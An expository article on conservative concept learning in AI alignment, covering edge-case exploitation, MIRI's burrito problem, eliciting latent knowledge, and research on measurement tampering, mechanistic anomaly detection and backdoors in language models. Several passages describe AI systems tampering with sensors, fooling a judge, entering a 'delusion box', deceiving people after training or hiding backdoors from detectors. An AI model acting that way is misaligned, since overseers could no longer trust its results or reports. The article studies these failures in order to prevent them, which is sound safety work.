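# Conservative concept learning: teaching goals that exclude atypical instances

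## What a conservative goal concept is and why one might want it

A conservative concept is a fairly simple rule, learned from examples, that accepts those examples and little else. In 2016, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the long-term safety of AI, posed the problem of training such concepts. They wanted to give a capable system a goal that it could not satisfy with an atypical case nobody had in mind. Machine learning researchers had already studied classifiers that recognise when an input is unfamiliar, but those classifiers label the inputs they are given. In the MIRI problem, the system searches for or builds something that its classifier will accept.

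The *goal concept* is the rule a system learns from examples for deciding whether something counts as achieving its goal. An *instance* is anything the rule can accept or reject, such as an object, an outcome or a plan. The learned concept may differ from the intended concept, which is the one held by the person who supplied the examples. A *false positive* is an instance that the learned concept accepts but the intended concept rejects, and a *false negative* is one that the learned concept rejects but the intended concept accepts. An *optimizer* is any process that searches among candidates for the one that scores highest. The danger is that it finds an *edge case*, which is an instance that formally satisfies the learned concept but is unlike the examples, and that people may not want.

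### The failure to prevent

The computer scientist Stuart Russell described the general problem in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014). When a system optimizes a function of n variables but its objective depends on only k of them, Russell wrote, it will often set the remaining variables "to extreme values", and if people care about one of those variables, the solution may be very bad for them. The system changes variables that its objective ignores because they trade off against the ones that count. For example, steel used in the handle of one screwdriver can't be used to make another screwdriver.

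*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the problem of conservative concepts with screwdrivers. In its example, a system is shown 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects, then asked to make screwdrivers. People would like fairly average ones, but extremely tiny screwdrivers may be cheaper and easier to produce, and the simplest description that separates the two sets of examples may well include them.

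Russell's remark holds most plainly for a system that maximizes something. Stuart Armstrong, in *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, asked what happens when the target is an ordinary value instead, say 15 widgets. Give the system the utility −(v − 15)², where v is the number of widgets, and let random events disturb production. The expected utility is then −Var(v) − (E[v] − 15)². Running the factory normally takes care of the second term. The first still rewards the system for pushing the variance down to an unusually low value, and it might do that by building excess capacity or taking control of its supply chain. So a modest target does not remove the pressure toward extremes. Nor would a conservative concept of "widget" on its own, because it restricts the product and leaves the method of production open. (MIRI's researchers also discussed conservative planning, which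 applies the same restriction to the steps of a plan.)

The oldest example dates from 2001, when the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed building simple machines that learn to recognise human happiness from faces, voices and body language, then hard-wiring what they had learned as the emotional values of more intelligent machines. Eliezer Yudkowsky, later one of the MIRI researchers behind the 2016 agenda, objected on a mailing list that "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" would also satisfy that goal. Hibbard (2003) quoted and answered this message in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*. In later versions of the objection, the mannequins became molecular smiley faces. Hibbard thought the objection unfair and replied that a machine that recognises expressions better than people do will not mistake a molecular picture for a smile. In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006),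 he also complained that Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning, a general framework that separates a machine's motives from its means, with one particular algorithm.

*Magical Categories* (Yudkowsky, 2008) answers the point about recognition by distinguishing the ability to tell things apart from the ability to classify them as intended. Telling a molecular smiley face from a human face is easy, since the two differ in almost every respect, but the training data don't determine whether the molecular one counts as a positive instance. Suppose the positive examples are three smiles and the negative ones are some frowns, two cats, a boat and a car. The system later encounters a fourth smile and two molecular smiley faces. One rule classifies the molecular faces as positive and another classifies them as negative, yet both rules fit every training label. The number of such rules is enormous.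 A black-and-white image of 256 by 256 pixels can take 2^65,536 forms, and there are 2^(2^65,536) ways to divide those forms into positive and negative. Which of the rules that fit the labels the learner adopts depends on its inductive bias, its built-in preference for some rules over others.

Better recognition therefore does not answer the objection. A learner need not pick the bad rule, but whoever builds it has to care which rule it prefers. A preference for simplicity alone tends to favour wide rules, because each exclusion that isn't needed to fit the examples makes a rule longer.

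### Simple and narrow

Yudkowsky's Arbital page *Conservative concept boundary* defines a conservative concept as one whose boundary around the positive instances is simple and also "classifies as few instances as possible as positive". He illustrated this with a game of guessing which category of numbers someone has in mind. The guesser learns that 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to the category and that 4, 14 and 28 do not. At least four rules fit all seven answers.

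| Rule | Numbers it accepts | Yudkowsky's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| All odd numbers | Infinitely many, including −1 and 9^999 | Simple |
| Odd numbers from 3 to 19 | Nine | Simple and conservative |
| Primes from 3 to 19 | Seven | Slightly more complicated, more conservative |
| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | Four | Conservative but not simple |

The number 9^999 is analogous to the molecular smiley face. It has the one property the rule requires but otherwise doesn't resemble 3 and 19, and an optimizer told to find a large member of the category would choose numbers like it.

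Narrow rules make mistakes too. If the person had all the primes in mind, "odd numbers from 3 to 19" wrongly accepts 9 and 15 and wrongly rejects 23. But the narrow rule's false positives can only lie between 3 and 19. Its narrowness also causes false negatives, which MIRI's researchers were willing to accept. MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, the write-up of a 2016 talk, uses the running example of a sandwich, which might be absurdly small, absurdly large or toxic and still technically count. A conservative system might refuse some good sandwiches, but that is a much less serious mistake than accepting a toxic one.

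However, the definition names two things to minimize, the length of the rule and the number of instances it accepts, without saying how to weigh one against the other. Both middle rows of the table look reasonable, and the definition gives no basis for choosing between them. Only the extremes are clearly wrong. Taylor and colleagues made the same point about screwdrivers. The simplest concept includes the tiny ones, while a perfectly minimal concept includes only the 10,000 objects in the training set. A system with the minimal concept might report that it cannot make any screwdriver, since it cannot copy any of those objects to the precision of the scan.

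A conservative goal for smiles might require smiles on actual human heads experiencing pleasure. Yudkowsky claimed only that the result would be closer to the intention than a sky full of molecular smiley faces, and that conservatism might serve as one component among several. He did not claim that it would make the machine safe, since even a machine that also stuck to familiar causes of smiling might hand out heroin.

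### The burrito problem

The case for conservatism is clearest when there are endless ways for things to go wrong. In Yudkowsky's burrito problem, an advanced AI that has seen five burritos and five non-burritos must make a real burrito that a person can safely eat.

A learner that selects the simplest rule separating the positive and negative examples won't add "and not poisonous" unless a negative example requires it. If the trainers add a burrito laced with botulinum toxin as a negative example, the learner may exclude botulinum but still accept ricin. If they then add one laced with ricin, it may still accept radioactive iodine-131. Each new negative example rules out one danger, so the trainers have to think of all of them.

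A conservative concept relies on the positive examples to rule out bad cases. The five good burritos contain no botulinum, ricin or iodine-131, nor any of the poisons that nobody listed, so a narrow rule around those five could exclude all these poisons without anyone naming them. The rule must apply to the burritos themselves rather than pictures of them, because a poisoned burrito can look exactly like a wholesome one. It must also allow a sixth burrito whose molecules differ from those of the first five. The five examples will also share features that do not matter. If they all happened to contain beef, a narrow rule might exclude a bean burrito along with the poisoned ones.

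Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, doubted that any of this needed separate treatment. In *To me, the most natural way* (2016), he first suggested keeping a probability distribution over what "burrito" might mean, then making the thing most likely to be a burrito rather than the most burrito-like thing. Yudkowsky was not sure this would help. If the negative examples are stale burritos and the positive ones are fresh, the thing most likely to be a burrito may be one fresher than any burrito that ever existed. Yudkowsky granted that a system that considered enough hypotheses, including "a burrito can't be too fresh", might still turn out conservative.

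Three days later, Christiano went further in *It seems critical to distinguish* (2016). Suppose the trainers have a judge, a process they can run to determine whether something is a burrito, and they reward the system according to its verdicts. He argued that any learner able to form the concept "definitely a burrito" would then have every reason to produce definite burritos, since they earn high reward, so nobody would need to build conservatism in. Christiano felt hopeless about the case where no such judge exists and the trainers just hope that the system extends the concept as they would. Yudkowsky asked in reply whether the judge was supposed to catch poisons that its builders did not know about.

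They disagree mainly about how strong the judge has to be. Christiano thought it might need to be only modestly more powerful than the producer, which looks practical if the judge inspects about one case in a hundred and can use 50 times the producer's resources on each. But he also called finding a way for the judge to win the biggest open problem for his approach. His argument makes conservatism redundant wherever a reliable judge is available, but it is weaker in the burrito problem, where the trainers have examples but no complete test.

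### Why avoiding false positives is not enough

A reader of the Arbital page asked whether a conservative concept is simply a classifier that avoids false positives while remaining simple. Another put the idea into a formula, with λ setting the weight on simplicity:

loss = 100(1 − λ) × (false positive rate) + (1 − λ) × (false negative rate) + λ × (complexity)

For the seven numbers, "all odd numbers" accepts all four positive examples and none of the three negative ones, so both error rates are zero. That leaves only the complexity term, on which "all odd numbers" scores best, so the formula selects the one rule in the table that is not conservative at all. Raising the penalty from 100 to a million changes nothing, because it multiplies an error rate of zero.

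Yudkowsky replied to the reader that describing the approach as avoiding false positives doesn't identify it, because every classifier is in some sense meant to avoid them. The examples may be ambiguous in ways the trainers don't know about. If so, the system lacks the information to work out what they meant and can only stay very close to the positive examples. The measured error rate won't reveal the ambiguity, because the trainers measure it on the kind of data they thought to collect.

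An optimizer makes a classifier's mistakes more serious. Suppose a classifier wrongly accepts only one in a million randomly drawn candidates. A search through a billion candidates will find about a thousand of these mistakes. If they tend to be easier to produce than true instances of the concept, the optimizer will select one of them.

Jessica Taylor analyzed a version of this gap the year before, in *Conservative classifiers* (2015). Let p(x) be the probability of input x in training, q(x) its probability when the system is in use, and c(x) the loss from trusting the classifier on x. Good performance in training establishes only that the average of c under p is at most 1. In the worst case, all the loss falls on a single input x, so c(x) = 1/p(x) and the expected loss in use is q(x)/p(x). That ratio may stay moderate if the data merely drift, but if an optimizer has settled on x, q(x)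 is 1 and the bound becomes 1/p(x), which grows without limit as x gets rarer in training.

Taylor's remedy was to trust the classifier on x with probability min{1, d × p(x)/q(x)} and otherwise to abort, for instance by asking a person. This keeps the worst-case expected loss from the classifier's mistakes at or below d, a limit that the designer chooses. She listed several weaknesses. The rule still trusts the classifier on every input with some probability, and it needs accurate predictions of q. It will also reject almost everything if the data include timestamps, because every new input then differs from every old one. As with the bean burrito, "unlike the examples" means little until someone has decided which differences count.

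### The methods considered in 2016

Taylor and colleagues considered the obvious ways to train a conservative concept and found an objection to each, but they didn't test any of the methods experimentally.

The simplest method is to train an ordinary classifier and have the system produce whatever the classifier accepts with the highest confidence. The negative examples that matter are then edge cases, and the training set contains hardly any. MIRI cited an image classifier that correctly labelled a picture a panda with 57% confidence, but labelled it a gibbon with 99% confidence after researchers made a tiny, carefully chosen change. Researchers can add such adversarial examples to the training set with correct labels, but people find weird cases hard to label, and the networks of the time still had other adversarial examples after that training. A later example supports this objection.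 In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker described breaking a defence from a top security conference by changing one character. The defence's accuracy was about 92% on clean images and 5% under his attack.

Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from observed behaviour, has much the same problem. By default the learner still learns a simple boundary between good and bad, and maximizing the resulting reward leads toward atypical cases at the edges of what it classifies as good.

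Generative adversarial training seems closer to what conservatism requires. One network, the actor, makes objects, while another, the critic, tries to tell them from the real examples, which pushes the actor toward typical objects. The objection is that telling objects apart is often far easier than making them. If the actor has no access to the exact shades of paint on the training screwdrivers, a sharp critic will reject everything it makes. MIRI raised the opposite worry, that an actor more capable than its critic could add strange features too subtle for the critic to catch. The method seems to need a critic sharp enough to catch toxins but not so sharp that it rejects objects over their shade of paint.

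Dimensionality reduction is meant to ignore irrelevant details, such as a screwdriver's shade of paint. It compresses each example to a few important features, and a generator then makes new objects that match the examples on those features alone. But the compressing network may have adversarial examples, strange objects that it maps close to ordinary screwdrivers. Taylor and colleagues thought that good anomaly detection, which flags inputs unlike the rest of the data, might reduce this problem. They suggested combining the two techniques, testing where the combination fails, and modifying it in response. They also mentioned defining the concept to include only the instances that are unambiguously positive given the examples, which avoids measuring similarity.

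They ended unsure what counts as a reasonable conservative concept, or whether conservative concepts are a natural kind, meaning a category with some real unity. People's intuitions about paint, size and poison may come from knowing what screwdrivers and burritos are for, and no general measure of narrowness would contain that knowledge. Yudkowsky worried separately that if designers rely on conservatism to stop a powerful optimizer, the optimizer will search for loopholes in the definition of "conservative" itself, and that even a simple, narrow concept may contain a few dangerous instances for it to find.

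### Four tests

These difficulties suggest four tests for any proposed method. First, the concept should accept good new instances, such as the sixth burrito. A bare list of the examples fails this test, and so does an overly sharp critic. Second, the concept should reject strange instances, including kinds that are missing from the negative examples, as ricin was. Third, it should keep rejecting them when an optimizer searches for exceptions. This is harder than the second test because a boundary can exclude every strange object that researchers try and still have a hole that a search will find. Fourth, the system should detect when its examples don't settle a case, so that it asks a person about the bean burrito instead of guessing.

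## Choosing what the concept covers and which examples to show

Before fitting a boundary, trainers have to decide what kind of thing it should surround, where the labels will come from and which examples to collect. Better fitting can't make up for a mistake in these decisions, because a learner may draw a tight boundary around the wrong thing.

### Appearances and causes

In the burrito problem, the concept has to include burritos and exclude pictures of them, but a system learns about burritos only through its sensors. The robotics researcher Chelsea Finn described a real case to a participant in the 2016 discussion of the problem. Her team showed a robot how to put a block into a slot, trained it to recognise success, then had it do whatever it would recognise as success. The robot held the block far from the slot, in a position where the block looked to its cameras as if it were inside.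 As the participant recalled, adding data on the robot's joint positions fixed this.

Taylor and colleagues doubted that adding sensors would keep working for highly capable systems, so they looked instead for a goal defined over the state of the world. In their example, a system with a detailed model of the world must put a sandwich in a room. A person places a real sandwich there, and the system records G, its estimate of the current state of the world. A function φ reduces any state to a short list of numbers, and the utility of a state S falls as the distance between φ(S) and φ(G) grows.

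The result then depends on the choice of φ. In state A, the room contains a real sandwich. In state B, the system has put a printed picture in front of the camera and a rock of the right weight on the scale, and has tricked the person into pressing the button that signals food. The sensors currently give the same readings in both states. But if the system moved the camera, it would see a sandwich in state A and the edge of the paper in state B. So if the designers choose φ to predict what the system would observe after any future action, φ(A) and φ(B) will probably differ.

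This fails if the system uses a *delusion box*. In state C, the system has unplugged the camera and the scale and connected itself to a virtual world that makes every future observation match what it would have seen in state A. A φ that only predicts observations can't distinguish A from C. Taylor and colleagues saw no reason for a system to do this for a sandwich, but thought it more likely if the real task were very hard.

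Taylor and colleagues suggested a repair that uses the system's state just before it enters the virtual world. At that point the system could still have backed out and found no sandwich, so φ should place that state far from A. If φ can change only slowly, C must also be far from A. For example, if the earlier state is 10 units from A and φ can change by at most 1 unit per step, C is at least 9 units away. They said the idea still needed formal and experimental work. One weakness is that the limit applies to each step separately, so a system that replaced its sensors gradually might cover the 10 units in small steps.

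Even if the system's model represents the sandwich, the goal still has to refer to that part of the model. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), studies this problem using an imaginary building called the SmartVault that protects a diamond. A predictor learns what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions, and the system chooses sequences whose predicted video looks good to people. Some of these sequences swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera.

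One remedy is to train a "reporter", an extra output that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer whether the diamond is still there. People supply the answers for easy cases where they are sure. Two different reporters would fit those answers. A *direct translator* converts the predictor's own variables, such as what occupies each point in space, into an answer. A *human simulator* predicts what a person would conclude from the video. The two agree on every easy case and differ only when the video misleads people. If people mislabel even one training case, the human simulator fits better because it reproduces the mistake. More labels of the same kind therefore can't guarantee that the reporter learns a concept of the diamond itself.

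### Good for the same reason as before

Christiano suggested another approach in the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022). Researchers would explain why the predictor expects to see a diamond in training cases where the diamond is really there, then check whether the same explanation covers a new case. Normally the image stays the same because light keeps reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms. If a robber swaps in a fake between two frames of video, the image stays the same only because the robber copied the diamond's appearance.

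Let f(x) be some property of the model's output on input x, such as whether the diamond appears safe, and let E[f] be its average over the training data. For a new input x*, *mechanistic anomaly detection* estimates how much of the difference f(x*) − E[f] comes from the reasons that explain the variation in training. Ordinary anomaly detection flags unusual inputs, but a model may process an unusual input in the usual way, or an ordinary input in an unusual way. This distinction could help a conservative concept include useful new instances. For example, a bean burrito might look acceptable for the same reasons as the beef burritos did, while a convincing fake would look acceptable for different reasons.

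Christiano acknowledged that ARC did not yet have an adequate notion of "explanation", and that finding explanations for large models might be impossible. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) addresses the formal side of the problem. Given an argument for why two models agree on the training data, an estimator predicts the second model's output on a new input from the first model's calculations. If the prediction differs from the first model's output, the reason for their agreement may no longer hold.

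Experimenters have mostly used substitutes that are easier to produce than an explanation. They also need cases where they know that a good-looking result has a bad cause, so they create the cause themselves. Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, built one set of cases from short Python programs in which a protector and a robber act on a vault containing a diamond. Three checks measure the vault's shine, its hardness and whether its printed description mentions a diamond. In a fake success, the diamond is gone but all three checks pass, perhaps because the robber left an equally hard rock and other code falsified the shine and description checks.

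The training data contained 5,000 cases in which the checks were reliable and 20,000 in which they might not be, and 10% of the second group were fake successes. The researchers scored detectors by AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random real success above a random fake one. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. Four techniques beat the simple baselines on the diamond programs, though the paper's text and summary table differ on how close they came to a classifier trained on the true answers. On a second dataset, stories about an AI that may fake its profits, some classifiers fitted to the reliable cases scored well below 0.5 because they had learned something that made fakes look better than real successes.

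In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained two language models to answer correctly when the prompt names someone like Alice and to use a faulty rule when it names someone like Bob. They trained some detectors only on easy questions with Alice-like names, and gave others the unlabelled test questions as well. The detectors then had to distinguish Alice-like from Bob-like cases on hard questions with new names, mostly by measuring how much the model's internal activity differed from its activity on the easy questions. The averages below are for the detectors trained on easy questions alone.

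| Task | AUROC, Mistral 7B | AUROC, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring numbers | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 | 0.53 |

The detectors worked well on arithmetic, but none worked across all tasks and models. Some of the failures occurred because Llama never learned to treat the two kinds of name differently on several other tasks, which left nothing to detect. That does not explain the sentiment results, because Llama did learn the faulty rule there. Johnston and colleagues concluded that such detectors might be useful where mistakes do little harm, but that high-stakes uses would need better detectors and better tests.

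A newer method did much better on a narrower problem. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) asked whether trusted examples can account for a model's output. They made many small changes to the trained model's parameters and recorded the loss on each example after each change. If two examples depend on the same internal mechanisms, their losses should rise and fall together. A new case is suspect if its loss correlates only weakly with the losses on all the trusted examples.

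They tested this on *backdoors*, planted behaviours that a particular trigger sets off. One language model replied with a hostile sentence when the user's biography indicated a software engineer, and otherwise answered normally. The new method reached an AUROC of 0.98 on this model, while the best of four rivals, all of which read the model's internal activity, reached 0.76. On a second model, which the researchers had trained to hide its backdoor from detectors of that kind, the figures were 1.00 and 0.91. For image classifiers they used a rating that rises as more attacks are blocked and falls as accuracy is lost, where 0.5 means no effect. When attackers had tampered with 5% of the training images, the method scored 0.93 and the best competing defence scored 0.83. At 0.1%, the scores were closer, at 0.63 and 0.59. These ratings are somewhat inflated, because the researchers set each detector's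 threshold where its rating was highest, which a user who didn't know which inputs were attacks couldn't do.

The bigger doubt is whether backdoors resemble the problem in the SmartVault. Keenan and colleagues say they succeeded because a backdoor must not disturb normal behaviour, so it tends to rely on parameter changes that barely affect normal outputs. But a model that predicts camera images might use the same knowledge of physics to predict a real diamond and a fake one. Christiano expected similar overlap in a related case, where a model predicts honestly in training and deceives people later, and only hoped that the mechanisms would still differ enough to separate. He also proposed more natural tests. In one, a language model writes a story in which a character gives a wrong answer, either because the model lacks the right answer or because it predicts that the character would lie.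 A detector given only examples of the first kind would have to flag the second.

### Fixed examples or a judge

All of these methods start from examples that people trust. Christiano (2016) argued that a learner with a good enough judge would find the concept "definitely a burrito" on its own.

Yudkowsky thought the judge would be harder to obtain. An ideal test for burritos might have to cover every poison that people could detect given enough computing power, and generalizing conservatively from a few sample burritos seemed much simpler to him. He also asked whether Christiano was assuming a judge that the learner could not bypass by seizing control of its reward channel.

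Christiano wanted the judge to evaluate the steps of a plan before the system took them, because he did not expect it to succeed just by looking at finished burritos. The judge could also examine the producer's calculations and change the producer's training to make those calculations easier to understand. The remaining danger was that the producer might think of a deception that the judge, though more capable overall, had not considered.

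A learner rewarded for favourable verdicts learns what earns them. If the judge sees only the video, as with the human simulator in the SmartVault, the learned concept covers everything that looks right on video. Using a judge therefore still requires choosing between appearances and causes. The judge has to be able to detect the relevant causes, and the learner must not be able to tamper with the judge.

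The judge also has to rule in time to prevent harm. Inspecting one burrito in a hundred may be enough to make poisoning unprofitable for the learner, but people might still eat the other 99. Conservatism may therefore still be useful early in training, before the learner has received many verdicts. Fixed examples avoid the need for a judge, but then nobody corrects the learner if it generalizes badly. The learner must prefer narrow rules and describe burritos in terms that make the right rule simple.

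Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed partly about how to find out who was right. Christiano favoured turning as much as possible into a learning problem and then testing which parts were hard, because he thought hand-written solutions had a poor record against learned ones. Yudkowsky worried that the experiments might mislead. A small model could appear to learn a concept perfectly because its test problems were just like its training problems, and any difference between the learned concept and the intended one might not show until a powerful system was already in use.

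### What varies and what stays the same

With fixed examples, a narrow learner requires whatever is constant across the positive examples and permits whatever varies. In the original data for the quirky language models, for instance, every normal prompt contained the name Alice, so a detector could score well by flagging any prompt without it. Johnston and colleagues replaced Alice and Bob with 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like names. When they compared the two versions using one detector on Mistral, its scores on the new version were the same or lower on every task except modular addition, and much lower on many. The old scores had depended partly on the normal prompts all happening to share a name.

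The choice of negative examples also matters. The AI researcher Patrick Winston used *near misses*, negative examples that differ from a positive one in a single important respect. Li and Zhao (2026), in *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI*, apply a similar idea to the written rules of organisations. They pair a case where a rule worked with a comparable case where it failed, and look for the one variable that accounts for the difference. If several variables changed, the pair mixes several lessons and needs to be split.

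Suppose a burrito is either fresh or stale, filled with beef or beans, and clean or poisoned. For each of these three features, a rule can require a particular value or ignore the feature. Eight rules fit a single positive example of a fresh, clean beef burrito, ranging from "anything at all" to "fresh, beef and clean".

| Burrito added | Label | Rules that still fit |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh, beef, clean | Positive | 8 |
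| Stale, beans, poisoned | Negative | 7 |
| Fresh, beef, poisoned | Negative | 4 |
| Stale, beef, clean | Negative | 2 |
| Fresh, beans, clean | Positive | 1 |

The second burrito rules out only the rule "anything at all", because it differs from the first in all three features and any of them could explain the negative label. The third is a near miss that differs from the first only in being poisoned, so every remaining rule must require a clean burrito. The fourth differs from the first only in freshness, so the burrito must also be fresh. The final positive example shows that the filling doesn't matter, which leaves the rule "fresh and clean".

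A learner that always adopts the narrowest rule learns the concept from just the first and last burritos. Both are fresh and clean, so it keeps those requirements without needing a poisoned example, and it ignores the filling because the filling varied. Near misses mainly help a learner that prefers wide rules, and they can leave one end of a range unbounded. A stale burrito labelled negative limits staleness but not the strange excess of freshness that worried Yudkowsky. The spread of the positive examples would have to set that upper limit.

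Varying the positive examples can also lead the learner to accept dangerous combinations. Suppose one good burrito contains additive P, another contains additive Q, and the two additives are harmless separately but toxic together. A learner whose rules treat each ingredient separately will ignore both additives, because each appeared in only one example, and will accept a burrito containing both. The trainers could prevent this by letting rules mention combinations, but the learner would then need many more examples before it accepted harmless ones.

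No choice of examples can teach a requirement that the learner cannot express. If "clean" covers only a fixed list of poisons and a fresh, clean burrito still makes someone ill, no rule over the three features can separate that burrito from the good ones. Li and Zhao treat such a failure as a sign that a variable is missing. The trainers must then add a feature to the description before another example can help.

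## Drawing the tightest boundary the examples force

Given one beef burrito and one bean burrito, both fresh and clean, a learner that always adopts the narrowest rule settles on "fresh and clean". Learning theory has an exact version of this step, with a proof that the resulting rule has no false positives as long as the learner can express the intended concept.

The learner starts with a *hypothesis class*, the set of rules it can consider. Its *version space* is the set of rules in the class that agree with the examples so far. An instance is in the *closure* of the positive examples if every rule in the class that accepts those examples also accepts that instance. In the burrito example, four rules accept both burritos: "anything at all", "fresh", "clean" and "fresh and clean". Only fresh and clean burritos satisfy all four, so they make up the closure.

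*Realizability* is the assumption that the intended concept is itself in the class. If it holds and the labels are correct, the proof takes two lines:

1. The intended concept accepts every positive example, so it is in the version space.
2. Every rule in the version space accepts everything in the closure, so the intended concept does too.

The proof doesn't depend on probability or on where a test instance comes from, so unlike an average error rate, it covers an instance that an optimizer found by searching a billion candidates. It also makes precise the 2016 suggestion by Taylor and colleagues that a concept should include only the instances that are unambiguously positive given the examples. No set larger than the closure is safe, because any instance outside the closure is rejected by at least one rule that fits all the positive examples, and that rule might be the intended one.

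The closure rejects every good instance whose label the examples don't determine. The number of these false negatives depends on the concept class.

This requirement is as old as the field. In Leslie Valiant's 1984 paper, the learner saw only positive examples, could ask whether a particular instance belonged to the concept, and had to produce a rule with no false positives. *What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable?* (Hanneke, Velegkas and colleagues, 2026) points out that this differs from the standard model computer scientists usually credit to that paper, in which a learner sees positive and negative examples and may occasionally err in either direction. Valiant remarked that someone studying elephants may prefer not to discuss how the attributes of non-elephants are distributed. The trainers in the burrito problem are in a similar position with poisons.

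### How many examples a rectangle needs

Suppose the learner knows only the weight and salt content of each burrito, and the intended concept is a range of acceptable weights and a range of acceptable salt contents. On a graph of weight against salt, the concept is a rectangle with sides parallel to the axes. The closure of the positive examples is the smallest such rectangle that contains them all. Negative examples don't change it, because it lies inside the intended rectangle and so already excludes everything the trainers could correctly label negative.

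To bound the share of good burritos that the smallest rectangle around the examples misses, we move a line inward from the left edge of the intended rectangle until the strip behind it contains a share e/4 of the good burritos. We do the same from the other three sides. If each strip contains at least one example, every good burrito outside the smallest rectangle lies in one of the strips, which together contain at most a share e of the good burritos.

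A random example misses a given strip with probability 1 − e/4, so n independent examples all miss it with probability (1 − e/4)^n, which is at most exp(−en/4). The chance that any of the four strips stays empty is therefore at most 4 exp(−en/4). This is no more than d once

n ≥ (4/e) ln(4/d).

For e = d = 0.05, the right-hand side is 80 × ln 80, or about 350.6. So with 351 examples, the learner has at least a 95% chance of missing no more than 5% of good burritos. The 5% limit applies only to burritos from the same source as the examples, but the learner makes no false positives on any burrito.

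Suppose some burritos contain a toxin that affects neither weight nor salt. The intended concept is now "right weight, right salt, no toxin", and no rectangle on the graph can express it. Realizability fails, so the first line of the proof no longer holds. The smallest rectangle accepts every poisoned burrito of ordinary weight and saltiness. A million more good burritos would not fix this, and they would not reveal it either, because they all fit the rule.

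If the trainers add toxin content as a third measurement, every good example has the value zero. The smallest box has no thickness in that direction, so it rejects any burrito with a trace of the toxin. The trainers can exclude poisoned burritos without showing the learner one, but only if they measure something that the poison changes.

More measurements also require more examples. With 100 features there are 200 strips, and the same argument asks for about 33,000 examples.

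### Which concepts positive examples can teach

Under realizability the closure is always safe, but for some classes it is useless. The *VC dimension*, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, determines which ones. A class *shatters* a set of points if, for every subset, some rule in the class accepts that subset and rejects the rest. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set the class shatters, or infinity if there is no largest one.

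A learner that sees both positive and negative examples can learn a class exactly when its VC dimension is finite. Learning from positive examples alone requires a stronger condition, which Mihaly Gereb-Graus established in 1989 and Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) restate in *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning*. A class is learnable this way exactly when the set of all finite intersections of its rules has finite VC dimension, and a learner can then succeed by outputting the closure.

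The intersection of two axis-aligned rectangles in the plane is another rectangle, and the class of such rectangles has VC dimension four. For classes closed under intersection, as this one is, Steve Hanneke proved in *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* (2015) that the closure algorithm's error shrinks as fast as any learner's could, up to a constant factor. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) uses the same algorithm to learn to check step-by-step reasoning without any negative examples.

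Half-planes, the rules that accept everything on one side of a straight line, are not closed under intersection. Their VC dimension is only three, but intersecting them produces convex polygons. Given any number of points on a circle, a polygon with its corners at some of them contains those points and none of the others, so convex polygons shatter arbitrarily large sets.

For half-planes, the closure is the convex hull of the examples, the shape a rubber band would make if stretched around them. Suppose the good instances all lie on a circle. The hull meets the circle only at the examples, so it rejects every new good instance, however many examples the learner has seen. The theorem rules out every other learner too, including those allowed to accept a small share of bad instances.

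One way around this is to let the learner ask questions, as Valiant did. Hanneke and colleagues give an algorithm that learns half-planes, and their equivalents in higher dimensions, by asking a person or process whether chosen instances belong to the concept. With high probability, the result has no false positives.

Asking questions isn't enough for every class, though. Suppose there are infinitely many items, and either all of them are edible or all but one are. This class has a VC dimension of one, so it is easy to learn from positive and negative examples if rare mistakes are acceptable. But a learner that must never accept the inedible item would have to check every item it accepts, and it can only check finitely many. Hanneke and colleagues prove that such a class is unlearnable in Valiant's model. The burrito problem is similar when any unfamiliar ingredient might be the poisonous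 one and the learner can't describe ingredients in terms of a feature that poisons share.

Another way around the problem is to assume more about the data. Lee, Mehrotra and Zampetakis (2025), in *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples*, give the learner unlabelled samples from a reference distribution as well as the positive examples. They assume that no set of instances is much more common in real use than in the reference distribution. In the simplest version, a set may be at most 1/σ times as common in real use, for some known σ. Every class with finite VC dimension, including half-planes, is then learnable.

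But the guarantee covers only the average error over instances in ordinary use. An optimizer can violate the assumption by choosing a single instance that is extremely rare in the reference distribution. Taylor encountered the same problem in 2015 when she compared how often an input occurs in training and in use.

### When the rule must belong to the class

A closure formed by intersecting many rules can be complicated even if each rule in the class is short. Since a conservative concept should be fairly simple, a designer might require the learner to output a rule from the original class. Learning theorists call such a learner *proper*.

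The closure may then be unavailable. Ben-David and colleagues give an example with three instances, 0, 1 and 2, and two rules, one accepting {0, 1} and the other {0, 2}. A learner that has seen only 0 should accept only 0, but neither rule does that. Whichever rule it picks, the other may be the intended one, and then the extra instance is a false positive. That instance might make up half of the cases in use. Choosing at random doesn't help enough, because the learner will still accept one of the two instances at least half the time.

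In 1987, Balas Natarajan showed that a proper learner can avoid false positives only if the closures it needs belong to the class. He conjectured that the same condition holds even if the learner is allowed some false positives. Ben-David and colleagues refuted this with a class containing {1}, {2} and every set {1, 2, i} where i is 3 or more. Suppose a learner has seen only 1 and 2, each many times. The closure {1, 2} isn't in the class, so the learner outputs {1, 2, M}, with M drawn at random from N possibilities. Any particular wrong instance has at most a 1/N chance of being M, so the designer can make the average number of false positives as small as they like by increasing N.

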